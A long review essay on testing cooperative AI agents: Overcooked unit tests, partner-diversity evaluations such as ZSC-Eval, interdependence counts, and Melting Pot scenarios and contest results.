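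### Situations without one right answer

Knott and colleagues left out situations with no single right answer, such as the onion test with an empty-handed partner. They met few of them, perhaps because they were looking for clear ones. A poster about the project describes the first step as finding situations "in which desired agent behavior is clear". To estimate how often an agent meets unclear situations in ordinary games, they could have sampled moments from recorded games and asked several people what each cook should do next.

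Unclear situations may be common. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) used a version of Overcooked in which agents choose whole tasks, such as chopping or delivering, instead of single steps. Many joint plans there earned similar returns, so success depended partly on whether the two agents followed the same conventions.

Discarding these situations biases the suite toward tests that an agent can pass without settling a convention with its partner. A training method that makes agents better at coping with unfamiliar kitchens will raise the score, but one that makes them better at learning a partner's habits will raise it little. An agent could pass every test and still get in its partner's way whenever two plans are equally good.

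How much it matters to discard unclear situations depends on the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar states caused most of the losses with new partners in the five original kitchens, and concluded that the original game was therefore a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination. A suite of clear-cut tests addresses the main problem in those kitchens. But Gessler and colleagues built some of the OvercookedV2 kitchens so that partners have to work out a shared protocol during the game, and discarding unclear situations there would remove much of what a tester wants to measure.

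Knott and colleagues suggested that future tests could accept any of several reasonable responses. In the example, an agent that fetched either an onion or a dish would pass, and one that stood in a corner would fail. This would bring back the discarded situations but weaken the tests, because each extra accepted response makes it easier to pass by luck. The tests would also miss the most likely failure, in which both cooks make reasonable choices that don't work together, such as both fetching a dish when the pot still needs an onion.

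Another solution is to have the partner commit to a task first. The tester could write one version in which the partner heads for the dishes, so the agent should fetch the onion, and another in which the partner heads for the onions, so the agent should fetch a dish. An agent that always fetches onions would pass only one. This turns an unclear situation into two ordinary agent robustness tests, though it leaves out the moment before either cook has moved, when a sensible agent might pick either task and be ready to switch.

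A tester could also give partial credit. In Wu and colleagues' negotiation tasks, a teammate presses for a larger share and threatens to walk away, while the model is instructed to seek the best total for both sides. The model scores 1 for full success, which includes reaching the best possible agreement, 0.5 for standing firm without full success, and 0 for giving in. The half mark reflects a judgment that standing firm and getting a worse result is better than giving in. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also report how often the two sides reached agreement and how many points they earned together, and they check how the comparison between models changes under other scoring rules. The leading models fully passed only 14% of the negotiation tests. They usually fell short because they accepted the teammate's weaker offer, but the agreements they reached kept most of the value available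 to the two sides.

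## What the Overcooked tests showed that reward did not

Knott and colleagues trained agents with several methods and checked whether the same methods did best on both their unit tests and validation reward. This was true in some comparisons, but in others a designer who looked only at reward would have chosen a different method from one who looked at the tests.

### How the agents learned

All the agents had recurrent networks and learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). After each batch of games, PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Each training run lasted between 16 and 48 hours and ended when the reward had not improved for five million time steps.

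The agents trained with models of people, not with people. The behaviour cloning (BC) models imitated the players in recorded games between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After removing games in which a player seemed disengaged, the researchers had 28 to 31 games for each of their four new kitchens. They split these into two groups with similar average reward, one for training partners and the other for validation partners. Each BC model therefore learned from about 15 games. The Theory of Mind (ToM) models were the hand-built planners with adjustable habits. When the researchers fitted a planner to the recordings, it paused on about 60% of time steps, because people cannot think and press keys as fast as the game allows.

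The researchers then varied four things:

- **The start of each episode.** In ordinary training, every game begins from the kitchen's usual starting position. With "diverse starts", it begins from a state sampled from the recorded human games.
- **The type of partner.** An agent trained with BC models, ToM models, or an equal mix.
- **The number of partners.** An agent had either a single partner or a population, usually of 20, from which the program drew a partner at random for each game.
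- **The ToM models' settings.** For populations, the researchers either picked the settings by hand to make the partners as varied as possible or drew them at random.

Diverse starts are meant to put the agent in states it would otherwise rarely see, because a policy that already earns good reward has little incentive to explore.

Ten of the 20 validation partners were BC models trained on the second group of recordings, and the other ten were ToM models whose settings the researchers chose by hand.

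### Five hypotheses

Knott and colleagues had five hypotheses. The main one was that unit test results would often conflict with validation reward. They also expected diverse starts to improve state robustness. They expected a ToM partner to improve it more than a BC partner would, because the ToM model is a planner and would behave sensibly in states the recordings never reached. They expected populations to help, especially on the agent robustness tests, and a mixed population to work better than an equally large population of only BC or only ToM models.

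Averaged over the four kitchens, the results were:

| Change in training | Unit test scores | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse starts instead of the usual start | Higher in almost every comparison | Level or lower |
| One ToM model instead of one BC model | Higher for state robustness, level or lower for the rest | Almost identical |
| 20 BC models instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| 20 ToM models instead of one | Level or lower | Level or lower |
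| 10 BC and 10 ToM models instead of 20 BC models | About the same | Clearly higher |

The unit tests and reward agreed on the effect of replacing one partner with 20 of the same type. This is unsurprising, because a change that makes an agent better or worse at the game overall should affect both.

None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. The most capable planner did much better, so impossible tests cannot explain most of the agents' failures.

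### Diverse starts

Validation reward and the unit tests gave the most conflicting results for diverse starts. Validation reward showed no benefit, or a loss, so a designer relying on it would have dropped the method. The tests showed a clear improvement in both state and agent robustness. The researchers compare this to image classification, where training a network to withstand deliberately misleading images can reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones.

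It is less clear how much reward the agents lost, and which agents lost it. In the full paper, Knott and colleagues write that validation reward stayed level for agents trained with BC models and fell for those trained with ToM models. In a shorter conference version, they write that it stayed level for agents trained with one partner and fell for those trained with 20. In both versions, reward stayed level with a single BC model and fell with 20 ToM models, but the versions conflict on 20 BC models and a single ToM model. The loss is therefore best established for agents trained with 20 ToM models. With diverse starts, those agents also did much worse than the others in one kitchen, Center Pots, which may account for part of the fall in the average.

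Center Pots was an exception on the tests too. There, diverse starts lowered the agent robustness score of agents trained with a ToM partner.

Later work casts doubt on a general trade-off between robustness and reward. When Gessler and colleagues started self-play games from varied states, the agents earned much more with unfamiliar partners, and in two kitchens they also earned more with copies of themselves. Their average return with a copy rose from 214 to 269 in Coordination Ring and from 163 to 184 in Counter Circuit.

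Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Knott and colleagues took their starting states from a few dozen human games, so an agent might have spent much of its training in situations that its own games rarely reach. Gessler and colleagues took states from games between the agents they were training, and collected new ones ten times as the agents improved. They also used different kitchens and measured reward with other trained agents as partners, whereas Knott and colleagues used models of people. Nobody has run both procedures in the same kitchens and measured reward with both kinds of partner.

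### One partner: a copier or a planner

Agents trained with one BC model and agents trained with one ToM model earned almost the same validation reward, but their test results differed. The agents trained with the ToM model did better on state robustness and the same or worse on everything else. Knott and colleagues suggest that training with a ToM partner lets an agent act reasonably in more states but makes it slightly less capable on average.

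The advantage disappeared when both agents trained with diverse starting states. This is probably because a planning partner and diverse starting states both take the agent to unfamiliar parts of the kitchen, so adding one to the other helps little.

That average also hid differences between kitchens that cancelled out. With diverse starts, agents trained with a ToM partner were slightly more robust to unusual states in Center Objects and Room, but less robust in Bottleneck, where the cooks share a narrow corridor. An average test score can hide a weakness just as an average reward can, which is a good reason to report results by kitchen and by test.

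### More partners

Populations of 20 BC models helped on every measure, even though all 20 learned from the same games and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers had considered training one model per person, but could not collect enough games from each. Part of the benefit may be that an agent trained with 20 partners can't rely on the quirks of any one model, only on what they have in common.

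Training with populations of ToM models had no effect or made things worse, which surprised Knott and colleagues. They suggest that the models varied so much that learning to play with all of them became too hard. Some planned one task ahead and others four, and how often they stepped aside after a collision ranged from never to always. If that is the cause, larger networks and longer training might fix the problem.

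To explore this, the researchers went back to Counter Circuit, one of the 2019 kitchens, and trained agents with each of the 20 hand-picked ToM models separately. Both test scores and validation reward varied widely from one partner to another. The researchers took this as support for their explanation, but the agent trained with the population might equally have done worse because many of the new partners were bad ones to learn from. When the researchers used only one ToM model, they chose the settings that best fitted the human recordings, so moving to a population changed the quality of the partners as well as their number.

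Two further results fit poorly with the idea that variety was the problem. All the measures rose slowly as the population of hand-picked ToM models grew to 500, the largest size tested. Settings drawn at random generally worked better than hand-picked ones, although in Bottleneck the hand-picked population did much better on validation reward and the memory tests. A BC or mixed population still clearly outperformed any population of ToM models.

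The mixed population is the weakest example of disagreement between tests and reward. Agents trained with it had about the same test scores as those trained with the BC population, perhaps a little better on agent robustness and a little worse on memory. Their validation reward was significantly higher, and Knott and colleagues suggest this is likely because the validation partners were half BC models and half ToM models, like the partners in training.

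The mixed population's whole gain in reward came from Bottleneck. If resemblance to the validation partners were enough by itself, the mixed population should have earned more in the other kitchens too. The resemblance may have mattered more in Bottleneck because of the corridor. An agent trained only with BC models may never have trained with a partner that wouldn't back out of the corridor, and some of the ToM validation partners probably wouldn't. In the other three kitchens, reward gave no more reason than the average test score to prefer the mixed population.

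### How much the disagreement proves

The main hypothesis was easy to confirm, because unit test scores that were mostly noise would also often disagree with validation reward. Knott and colleagues describe the two measures as relatively uncorrelated but give no correlation coefficient, and they base the claim on comparisons between training methods with five agents per method. The disagreement therefore shows that the tests measure something other than validation reward, but not whether what they measure matters.

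The result for diverse starts is better evidence, because the researchers predicted its direction and scores rose in almost every comparison, which noise would not have caused. The prediction was fairly safe, since diverse starts train an agent in unusual states and the state tests also place it in unusual states. But the agents had not trained on the test situations, and their agent robustness scores rose too.

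Another easy check would be to split the test suite in half at random. If agents' scores on one half predicted their scores on the other half better than validation reward did, the suite would be measuring a stable trait of the agents rather than noise. But this would not show that the trait makes an agent a better partner for people, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

### Do the tests predict play with people?

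There is no direct evidence that the tests predict how well an agent will play with people. Knott and colleagues wrote the tests and chose the validation partners, but they didn't check either against games with people. Their preliminary games with people were too noisy for such a check without a huge sample, and they argue that even a good user study would miss most of the unusual situations that come up once an agent has many users.

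They said explicitly that they used validation reward as a baseline for comparison and did not intend it to measure robustness. It also may not accurately predict average reward with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human games with games played by BC models in three of the original kitchens, and found that the models' behaviour covered only part of the human range. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) adds that an agent trained with such a model can easily exploit an evaluation that uses a similar one, and therefore relies on human players to assess agents trained that way. Holding out some partners for testing doesn't fully solve this because, as Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), test partners can be varied and new to the agent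 without resembling the partners it will meet in the real world.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, measured the problem. They ranked five training methods by how well the agents did with people, then ranked them again using three types of simulated partner. To compare two rankings they used Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks, then for five methods

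r = 1 − (Σ d²)/20.

Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed ones give −1. Swapping two neighbouring methods costs 0.1.

| Simulated partners | Agreement with people, Coordination Ring | Agreement with people, Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| BC models of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Agents trained to have particular preferences | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In Counter Circuit, testing with the BC models swapped the methods that came first and third with people, so anyone using those models to choose an agent would have picked the wrong one. The third type of partner, which Wang and colleagues designed, did much better. They trained these partners with extra rewards or penalties for events in the kitchen, and cite the 2021 study for the idea of covering edge cases as well as common behaviour.

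Five methods are very few for comparing rankings. A random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time and 0.6 or more about 18% of the time. Ordinary self-play also came last with every partner, as it did with people, which makes the correlations higher than they would be among the stronger methods alone.

Nobody appears to have done the same for the unit tests. A researcher could rank a set of agents by test score and by validation reward, and see which ranking better matches results with people. Recordings of people playing with the agents would be a better basis for comparison than average reward with people, because the tests are meant to find failures that barely affect an average. The researcher could find moments in the recordings that match a test, such as a person carrying a soup towards an agent that stands in the way, and check whether agents that fail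 the test also fail in those moments.

Some studies are now large enough to try this. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 73 people played games of 200 time steps with agents from six training methods. One game per person with each agent gives 14,600 time steps per method. If a matching moment came up once in 1,000 steps, the recordings would contain about 15 for each method. That is enough to notice an agent that nearly always fails, but too few to distinguish a pass rate of 50% from one of 65%.

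### What later researchers did with the suite

Other researchers have used the ideas behind the suite more than the suite itself. Ruhdorfer's adaptation for two other kitchens is the closest to a replication, but Ruhdorfer did not check the scores against results from play with people, and no one else seems to have done so independently.

In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a multiple-choice test for language models. They credit unit testing as the inspiration and, like the 2021 team, picked edge cases by hand and discarded ambiguous ones. They kept 66 situations, with 25 from Overcooked, 28 from Hanabi, and 13 from two games about chasing or escaping an adversary in a maze. For each situation they wrote three questions, one about the surroundings, one about what the partner intends or needs, and one about the best next action.

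The question about the next action is similar to a unit test, but it has no time limit or moving partner. The model only has to recognise the right action, not carry it out as an agent in the kitchen must. The other two questions help locate a failure, which matters because a model that misreads the kitchen needs a different fix from one that reads it correctly but misjudges its partner.

The models of that time did best on questions about the surroundings and worst on questions about the next action, where some did worse than random guessing. GPT-4-turbo was well ahead of the others on all three questions. It was also the best language model in complete games of Overcooked, where it scored higher than the reinforcement learning agents in three of the five original kitchens. The comparison with those agents is less direct, because in the complete games a separate program turned the language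 model's choices, such as picking up an onion, into individual moves and filtered out impossible ones.

Knott and colleagues, whose agents all learned in a single layout, suspected that true robustness would require training in many kitchens. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the study with 73 people, later generated kitchens automatically and trained one agent across them with a population of partners. People earned more with this agent than with any other in both kitchens they tried, even though it had never trained in either and most of the others had. They also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

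The same team used a designed situation to find out whether the agents in their partner population had different habits, which a useful population of training partners needs, rather than to pass or fail them. They placed each agent below a pot in Counter Circuit, holding an onion and facing left, and recorded what it was likely to do next. Some agents preferred to move left and others to move up or use the pot. A test author could use this kind of probe on the ambiguous situations that the 2021 team discarded.

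The strongest Overcooked players of late 2026 are policies that language models wrote as computer code, rather than neural networks trained in the game. Chirra and colleagues had language models write these policies and revise them based on games the code played with copies of itself, then paired policies written in separate sessions. With all four language models they tried, these pairs scored higher than pairs of agents from any earlier method in all six OvercookedV2 kitchens. In one kitchen where partners have to agree on a signal during the game, independently trained self-play agents averaged −81 points together, while policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172, almost the same as with their own copies.

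The 65% ceiling therefore describes the networks of 2021. A tester would have to rewrite many of the tests for OvercookedV2, which has different rules. Nobody seems to have run the tests on policies written as code, which would also allow a more literal kind of unit test. Unlike a neural network, a program may well have a separate function for choosing the next task, and a tester could call it directly on a state where the pot is full and the partner has stopped moving.

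## Tests that vary the partner: scripted cooperators and unfamiliar teammates

The Overcooked tests of 2021 put an agent in a designed situation for a short time. A tester can instead run whole games from the usual start and design only the partner. The partner can be a simple script meant to prompt one particular response. Testers can also use a large group of partners whose different habits cover more of the behaviour an agent might meet.

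### Counting useful hand-overs

A whole game has no single moment to mark as a pass or a fail, so the tester needs something to count. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) count how often one cook's action enables the other to do something useful. They call this constructive interdependence.

The definition borrows from STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that dates from 1971. STRIPS describes the kitchen as a set of facts, such as "this counter is empty". Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before a cook can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent if the earlier one makes true something that the later one requires:

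facts added by the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's action.

The interdependence is constructive if the object involved ends up as part of the goal and does not loop, meaning that the giver never gets it back in the same state and the receiver never held it in that state before.

Suppose cook A puts an onion on a counter at step 40, which makes the fact "onion on counter" true. At step 46, cook B picks up the onion, which B can do only because that fact holds. B puts the onion in a pot, and one of the cooks later serves the soup. The pair scores one constructive interdependence because the onion reached the goal without going back to A. If B had left the onion on another counter until the end of the game, the exchange would not have counted, because the onion would never have reached a soup. If A had taken the onion back, the exchange would have been a loop.

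The rule against loops can exclude real help. In a longer version of the paper, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) imagine a rescue team in a burning house. A nurse hands a medical kit to a colleague to free up space, takes it back later and treats a victim with it. The exchange was useful, but the rule excludes it because the kit came back unchanged. They solve this by adding a label to the kit's state that records why it changed hands, which requires the designer to foresee such cases.

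The count also leaves out help that involves no object, such as stepping out of a corridor. Other researchers measure some of this separately. For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports how many times a cook is blocked per delivered soup, along with human partners' ratings of how fluent the teamwork felt.

### A partner that keeps offering onions

In the Counter Circuit kitchen, a corridor runs around a long central counter. Either cook can make soup alone by walking around it, but Carroll and colleagues pointed out that it is faster for one cook to put onions on the counter and the other to pick them up from the far side, cook them and serve the soup. Biswas and colleagues wrote a script that puts onions on the counter in every game, whatever the other cook does. The tested agent only has to notice the onions and do the rest.

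They tested agents from four training methods published between 2021 and 2023, called FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. All four methods first create a population of partners through self-play and then train the agent with partners from that population, mainly to earn reward. The averages over 50 games were:

| Agent | Reward | Constructive interdependencies | Upper bound | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
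| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 4.425 | 88.88% |
| MEP | 43.33 | 0.83 | 6.59 | 75.55% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The upper bound is the number of constructive interdependencies there would have been if both cooks had followed the joint strategy. COLE and MEP reached about an eighth of it. The bound differs between agents and is zero for the two agents that served nothing, so it seems to depend on how many soups the pair served. If so, it understates how many onions a fully cooperative cook could have used in the same time.

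Reward alone would have exposed these failures. When paired with copies of themselves in the same kitchen, COLE and HSP had each earned 120, MEP 100 and FCP 60. The scripted partner caused the drop, and the count helps explain why.

Ignoring the offered onions doesn't fully explain the failure, because an agent that ignores them can still fetch its own and cook alone, and HSP and FCP didn't do even that. The onions piling up on the counter may have confused them, as irrelevant objects confused the agents of 2021, or the partner may have got in their way. A unit test could separate these explanations by putting the same onions on the counter, having the partner stand still in a corner, and checking whether the agent serves a soup.

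### Required and optional cooperation

Biswas and colleagues distinguish kitchens where both cooks have to take part from those where one could do everything, such as Counter Circuit. Forced Coordination needs both because one cook can reach only the onions and dishes, and the other only the pots and the serving area.

The researchers recruited 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot, to play with the four agents in both kitchens. The average results were:

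| Agent | Reward (optional) | Constructive (optional) | Offers ignored (optional) | Reward (required) | Constructive (required) | Offers ignored (required) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Reward and constructive interdependence had a correlation of 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures shared about 66% of their variance in the first case and 4% in the second. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward reliably indicates cooperation only where cooperation is required.

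The high correlation follows largely from the layout. In Forced Coordination, every soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side, so it takes four hand-overs. Each soup is worth 20 points, so the averages in the table imply 3.9 to 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents. The count in that kitchen is therefore about four times the number of soups, and it provides almost no information beyond the reward.

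In Counter Circuit, the count does show a difference that reward does not. COLE and HSP both earned a reward of 120 when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP averaged 1.82. With human partners, however, COLE ranked first on both measures, so either one would have led to the same choice of agent.

The "offers ignored" figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Biswas and colleagues count putting an onion on a counter as an offer, but a person may do it only to free their hands for a dish. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agents could earn nothing without accepting offers, they left 37% to 41% of them unused. The rate of 70% or more in the kitchen where accepting was optional is still much higher, but the excess over an ordinary rate is smaller than the raw figure.

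### Is working alone a failure?

An agent that has to work with strangers may earn more reward on average by cooking alone, and these agents trained mainly for reward. The joint strategy is faster only if the other cook takes part. If an agent puts onions on the counter and its partner never collects them, the agent produces no soup.

The games with a behaviour cloning model of human players support this. In the optional kitchen, HSP earned the highest reward, 160, with 4.5 constructive interdependencies. COLE had the most interdependencies, 7.52, but earned only 100.

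The agents' behaviour is harder to justify with the scripted partner, which offers onions throughout the game and is therefore easy to predict. Using its onions saves the agent a walk around the counter. But to call the agent's behaviour a failure, a tester needs to know how much soup it lost. If the best possible teammate earned 40 points with this script, COLE's 36 would be close to the maximum, and ignoring the onions would hardly matter. If the best teammate earned 160, COLE would be wasting most of the help. Biswas and colleagues report the upper bound in interdependencies rather than reward, so their results can't settle this.

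Biswas and colleagues argue that people lose trust in a teammate who never responds to them, so ignored offers may also matter even when they don't reduce the amount of soup delivered. If so, a designer might accept a slightly lower reward for an agent that takes the onion it is offered. Whether to accept that depends on what the agent is for, and the tester should decide before choosing a pass mark.

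### Training on the count

Biswas and colleagues also tried adding the count to the training reward:

new reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence.

FCP, MEP and HSP agents trained for five million time steps with and without the extra term. The count of constructive interdependencies rose steadily with the term but barely changed without it. Task reward was about the same either way.

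The researchers see this as good news because the agents learned to cooperate without delivering less soup. But the agents didn't deliver more soup either, which fits the view that working alone was a sound strategy with those training partners. Learning to cooperate might help with people who want to cooperate, but these preliminary experiments did not test that.

Once agents are trained to raise the count, a high count is weaker evidence of cooperation, because it may mainly show that the training worked. For example, an agent beside the pot could put its onion on the counter and wait for its partner to put it in the pot. This wastes time, but it meets the definition of a constructive interdependence, since the onion changes hands once and ends up in a soup. The rule against loops excludes passing one onion back and forth, but not passing every onion once for no reason.

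A tester can still learn something by pairing the agent with partners it did not train with. The scripted partner would remain a fair test if it stayed out of training, especially if the tester judged the agent by how much soup was served. A second script could stop offering onions halfway through the game. An agent that had learned to respond to its partner would go back to fetching its own onions, while one that had only learned to wait at the counter would keep waiting.

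### Choosing partners by the response they need

One script can test only the response its author thought of. Wang and colleagues' partners with trained preferences are part of ZSC-Eval, a toolkit that covers a wider range of responses. The researchers also compare each agent with the best teammate they can find for the same partner, a comparison missing from the onion test.

Each partner gets its own set of weights w for game events, such as picking up a dish or putting an onion on a counter, and trains on the reward

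r_w = r + Σ w_j φ_j,

where r is the ordinary reward and φ_j shows whether event j happened. A partner with a positive weight on placing onions on counters will tend to do that often. Wang and colleagues limit the size and number of the weights to avoid very strange behaviour, and they keep r in the sum so that partners don't sabotage the team. A second agent trains alongside each partner on the ordinary reward alone. It becomes an approximate best response, meaning roughly the best teammate for that partner.

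The next step is to pick a small, varied set from the candidates. Two partners can behave differently but need the same response, in which case testing with both adds little. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses rather than the partners. They describe each best response by how often each event happens, put the similarities between responses in a matrix, and look for the set of partners whose matrix has the largest determinant. For two best responses with vectors of length one and similarity s, the determinant is

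1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s².

This is 0 if the two responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The final set also includes less skilled versions of the chosen partners, saved earlier in training.

The score is the agent's return with a partner divided by the best response's return with the same partner. An agent that earns 60 scores 0.75 if the best response earns 80, and 0.3 if the best response earns 200. Dividing this way keeps a skilled partner from inflating the agent's score. With this measure, Wang and colleagues found that the methods of the time did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones. They also found that the methods scored nearly the same on Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. In a small football task, ordinary self-play scored 0.20 and six other methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

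The ratio depends on having a good best response. *CooT* (2025), which follows the same procedure, lists best-response returns for 53 partners. Three of them are zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. Either training failed to find a good teammate for those three partners, or no teammate could have earned anything with them. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library of tasks and teammates, reduces the risk of missing a good response by trying every trained response with every teammate and keeping the highest return for each teammate. It also warns that two teammates can seem to need different responses only because each trained response fails when its teammate's behaviour changes slightly.

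A more serious problem is that the way Wang and colleagues combine scores can hide failures. They use the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but an agent that fails completely with one partner in five can get the same score as an agent that copes with all of them. Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing the spread of the middle half, but this still leaves out the worst quarter.

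The partners come from a list of events that a person wrote, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list may not represent the partners an agent will meet in use. The kind of partner affects how well agents perform. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that are supposed to adapt to a teammate during play. The agents did moderately better with unfamiliar teammates trained by reinforcement learning than with hand-written ones, and hardly improved over time with either.

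### Melting Pot: strangers with goals of their own

In mixed-motive games, a good agent has to cooperate without letting others take advantage of it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a large set of tests for such situations.

Each test, called a scenario, combines a game world with a background population of trained agents whose policies are fixed. In Clean Up, for example, the world has a river and a field of berries. Players earn reward by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each player would prefer that others do it. The tested agents, called the focal population, may train in this world for as long as their designers like, but they meet the background population only in the test.

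The designers usually start with an idea of how a background player should behave and write a reward to produce that behaviour. For more complex behaviour, they train several simple skills and join them with a few lines of code. One Clean Up player, for instance, cleans only while others are cleaning. The designers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

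There are three kinds of scenario:

- In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the question is whether their way of living together survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' customs.
- In universalization mode, copies of a single tested agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

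To show why agents need testing both as a minority and as a majority, Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. They also point out that designers could easily include universalization in training, and it would then no longer test how agents cope with new situations.

The main score is the focal per-capita return. If m of the players are tested agents and R_i is the return of player i, it is

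(1/m) Σ R_i, summed over the tested agents only.

Leibo and colleagues rescale scores so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter", which trained directly on the test scenario. A score of 0.5 is therefore halfway between the results of those two agents, and it would fall if an agent better than the current best joined the comparison.

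In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite from about 85 scenarios to more than 250, in over 50 worlds. They explain that the total return of all players would not work as the main score because it is always zero in zero-sum games, and they suggest measuring the effect on the background players separately.

The 2021 results included several failures that did not show up in training scores. Some agents were "prosocial", meaning they had trained on the group's shared reward. In Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating pays well but is risky, two types of prosocial agent did about as well in self-play as the same types trained on individual reward. With unfamiliar partners, the prosocial agents' scores fell closer to those of a random agent. They had met only cooperators in self-play, so they had never learned to deal with players who took advantage of them.

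But selfish training was not always better. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance. In a game about running chemical reactions, one type of agent did well in self-play and with unfamiliar agents but badly in universalization mode. Some agents of this type had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

These agents are now old, but researchers still use the test design. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies it to language-model agents that interact with unfamiliar partners in natural-language simulations. Researchers now also keep test partners out of training when policies are written as code. Chirra and colleagues told their language models to use self-play only to find faults, because the evaluation score would come from play with partners the models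 could not test against.

### What the Melting Pot contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that tested whether the score would remain valid when people tried hard to raise it. The organisers chose four mixed-motive worlds and gave teams 22 scenarios to practise on. Twenty-three teams entered the final evaluation, which used 51 other scenarios with 80 episodes each. Eight teams beat the best earlier agent.

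The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each world. The programs could tell their own team's players from background players, and the developers improved them by watching where they went wrong. The top two teams did very well in some worlds and very badly in others, and an average over all four worlds doesn't show this.

Teams with a high focal return also often left the background players with little. In one recorded game about claiming territory, two tested agents first removed the only background player and then divided the land peacefully between themselves. Suppose the three players would have earned 10 points each by sharing the land, and the two tested agents earn 15 each without the third. The total is 30 in both cases, but the focal per-capita return rises from 10 to 15, so a contest meant to promote cooperation would reward the attack.

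Trivedi and colleagues had expected reinforcement learning agents not to exploit the difference between tested and background players, but had not accounted for hand-written programs. They concluded that a future contest should rank entries separately in each world and use several measures of how all players fare. They also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the practice ones. The teams had already received scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios during a practice phase and could adjust their agents afterwards.

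A unit test would easily have caught the attack on the outsider, if somebody had thought to write one. The tester could place two tested agents near a peaceful stranger and check whether the stranger is still there after 200 steps. In the contest, the behaviour arose on its own because many agents played many games, and the organisers found it by watching recordings.

### Coverage and diagnosis

An average score across many partners is better evidence that an agent can cope with unfamiliar teammates than a pass in one test, though it is less useful for finding out what went wrong. An agent that scores 0.9 with eleven partners and 0 with the twelfth averages 0.825, the same as an agent that scores 0.825 with all twelve, but only the first has a fault that a designer could look for.

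Publishing the score for each partner helps, but those scores are less precise than the overall average. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests each agent in 120 episodes, five in each role with each of 12 partners. If returns vary by 20 points from one episode to the next, the standard error is about 1.8 points for the overall average but 6.3 points for a single partner, which has only 10 episodes. A large drop in score with one partner would still be visible, but a moderate one could easily be noise.

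Another approach is to label each scenario with the demands it makes and infer agents' abilities from their scores. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, did this for the Melting Pot contest. The organisers had marked each scenario for 16 demands, such as whether it requires reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept the seven that were associated with lower scores and were not duplicates. For each entry, they estimated an ability θ for each demand and a base rate ρ. The predicted score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, θ for each demand that is present and ρ for each that is absent. For example, if ρ is 0.95 and θ for reciprocity is 0.5, the predicted score is 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in a scenario with none of the demands and 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37 in one that requires only reciprocity.

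Entries with high contest scores had higher base rates, so they did especially well where cooperation was not needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. This suggests that the ranking partly rewarded general competence over the social skills the contest was about. The estimates are rough because some demands appear in few scenarios and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly. Teaching and sanctioning always appear in the same scenarios, so no analysis of the scores could show which of the two an agent lacks. That would take a new scenario that requires only one of them.

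A small set of narrow scripts is a middle option between a single test and a large population of partners. *PopGen* (2026) uses four hand-written partners in Overcooked, none of which appears in training: one only fetches onions and fills the pot, one only fetches a dish and serves, one fills the pot and starts it cooking but never serves, and one waits at the pot and then serves the soup. Each leaves a different part of the work to the tested agent. If an agent scores well with a partner that serves but gets nothing with the one that only fills the pot, the tester should first check whether the agent can serve soup.

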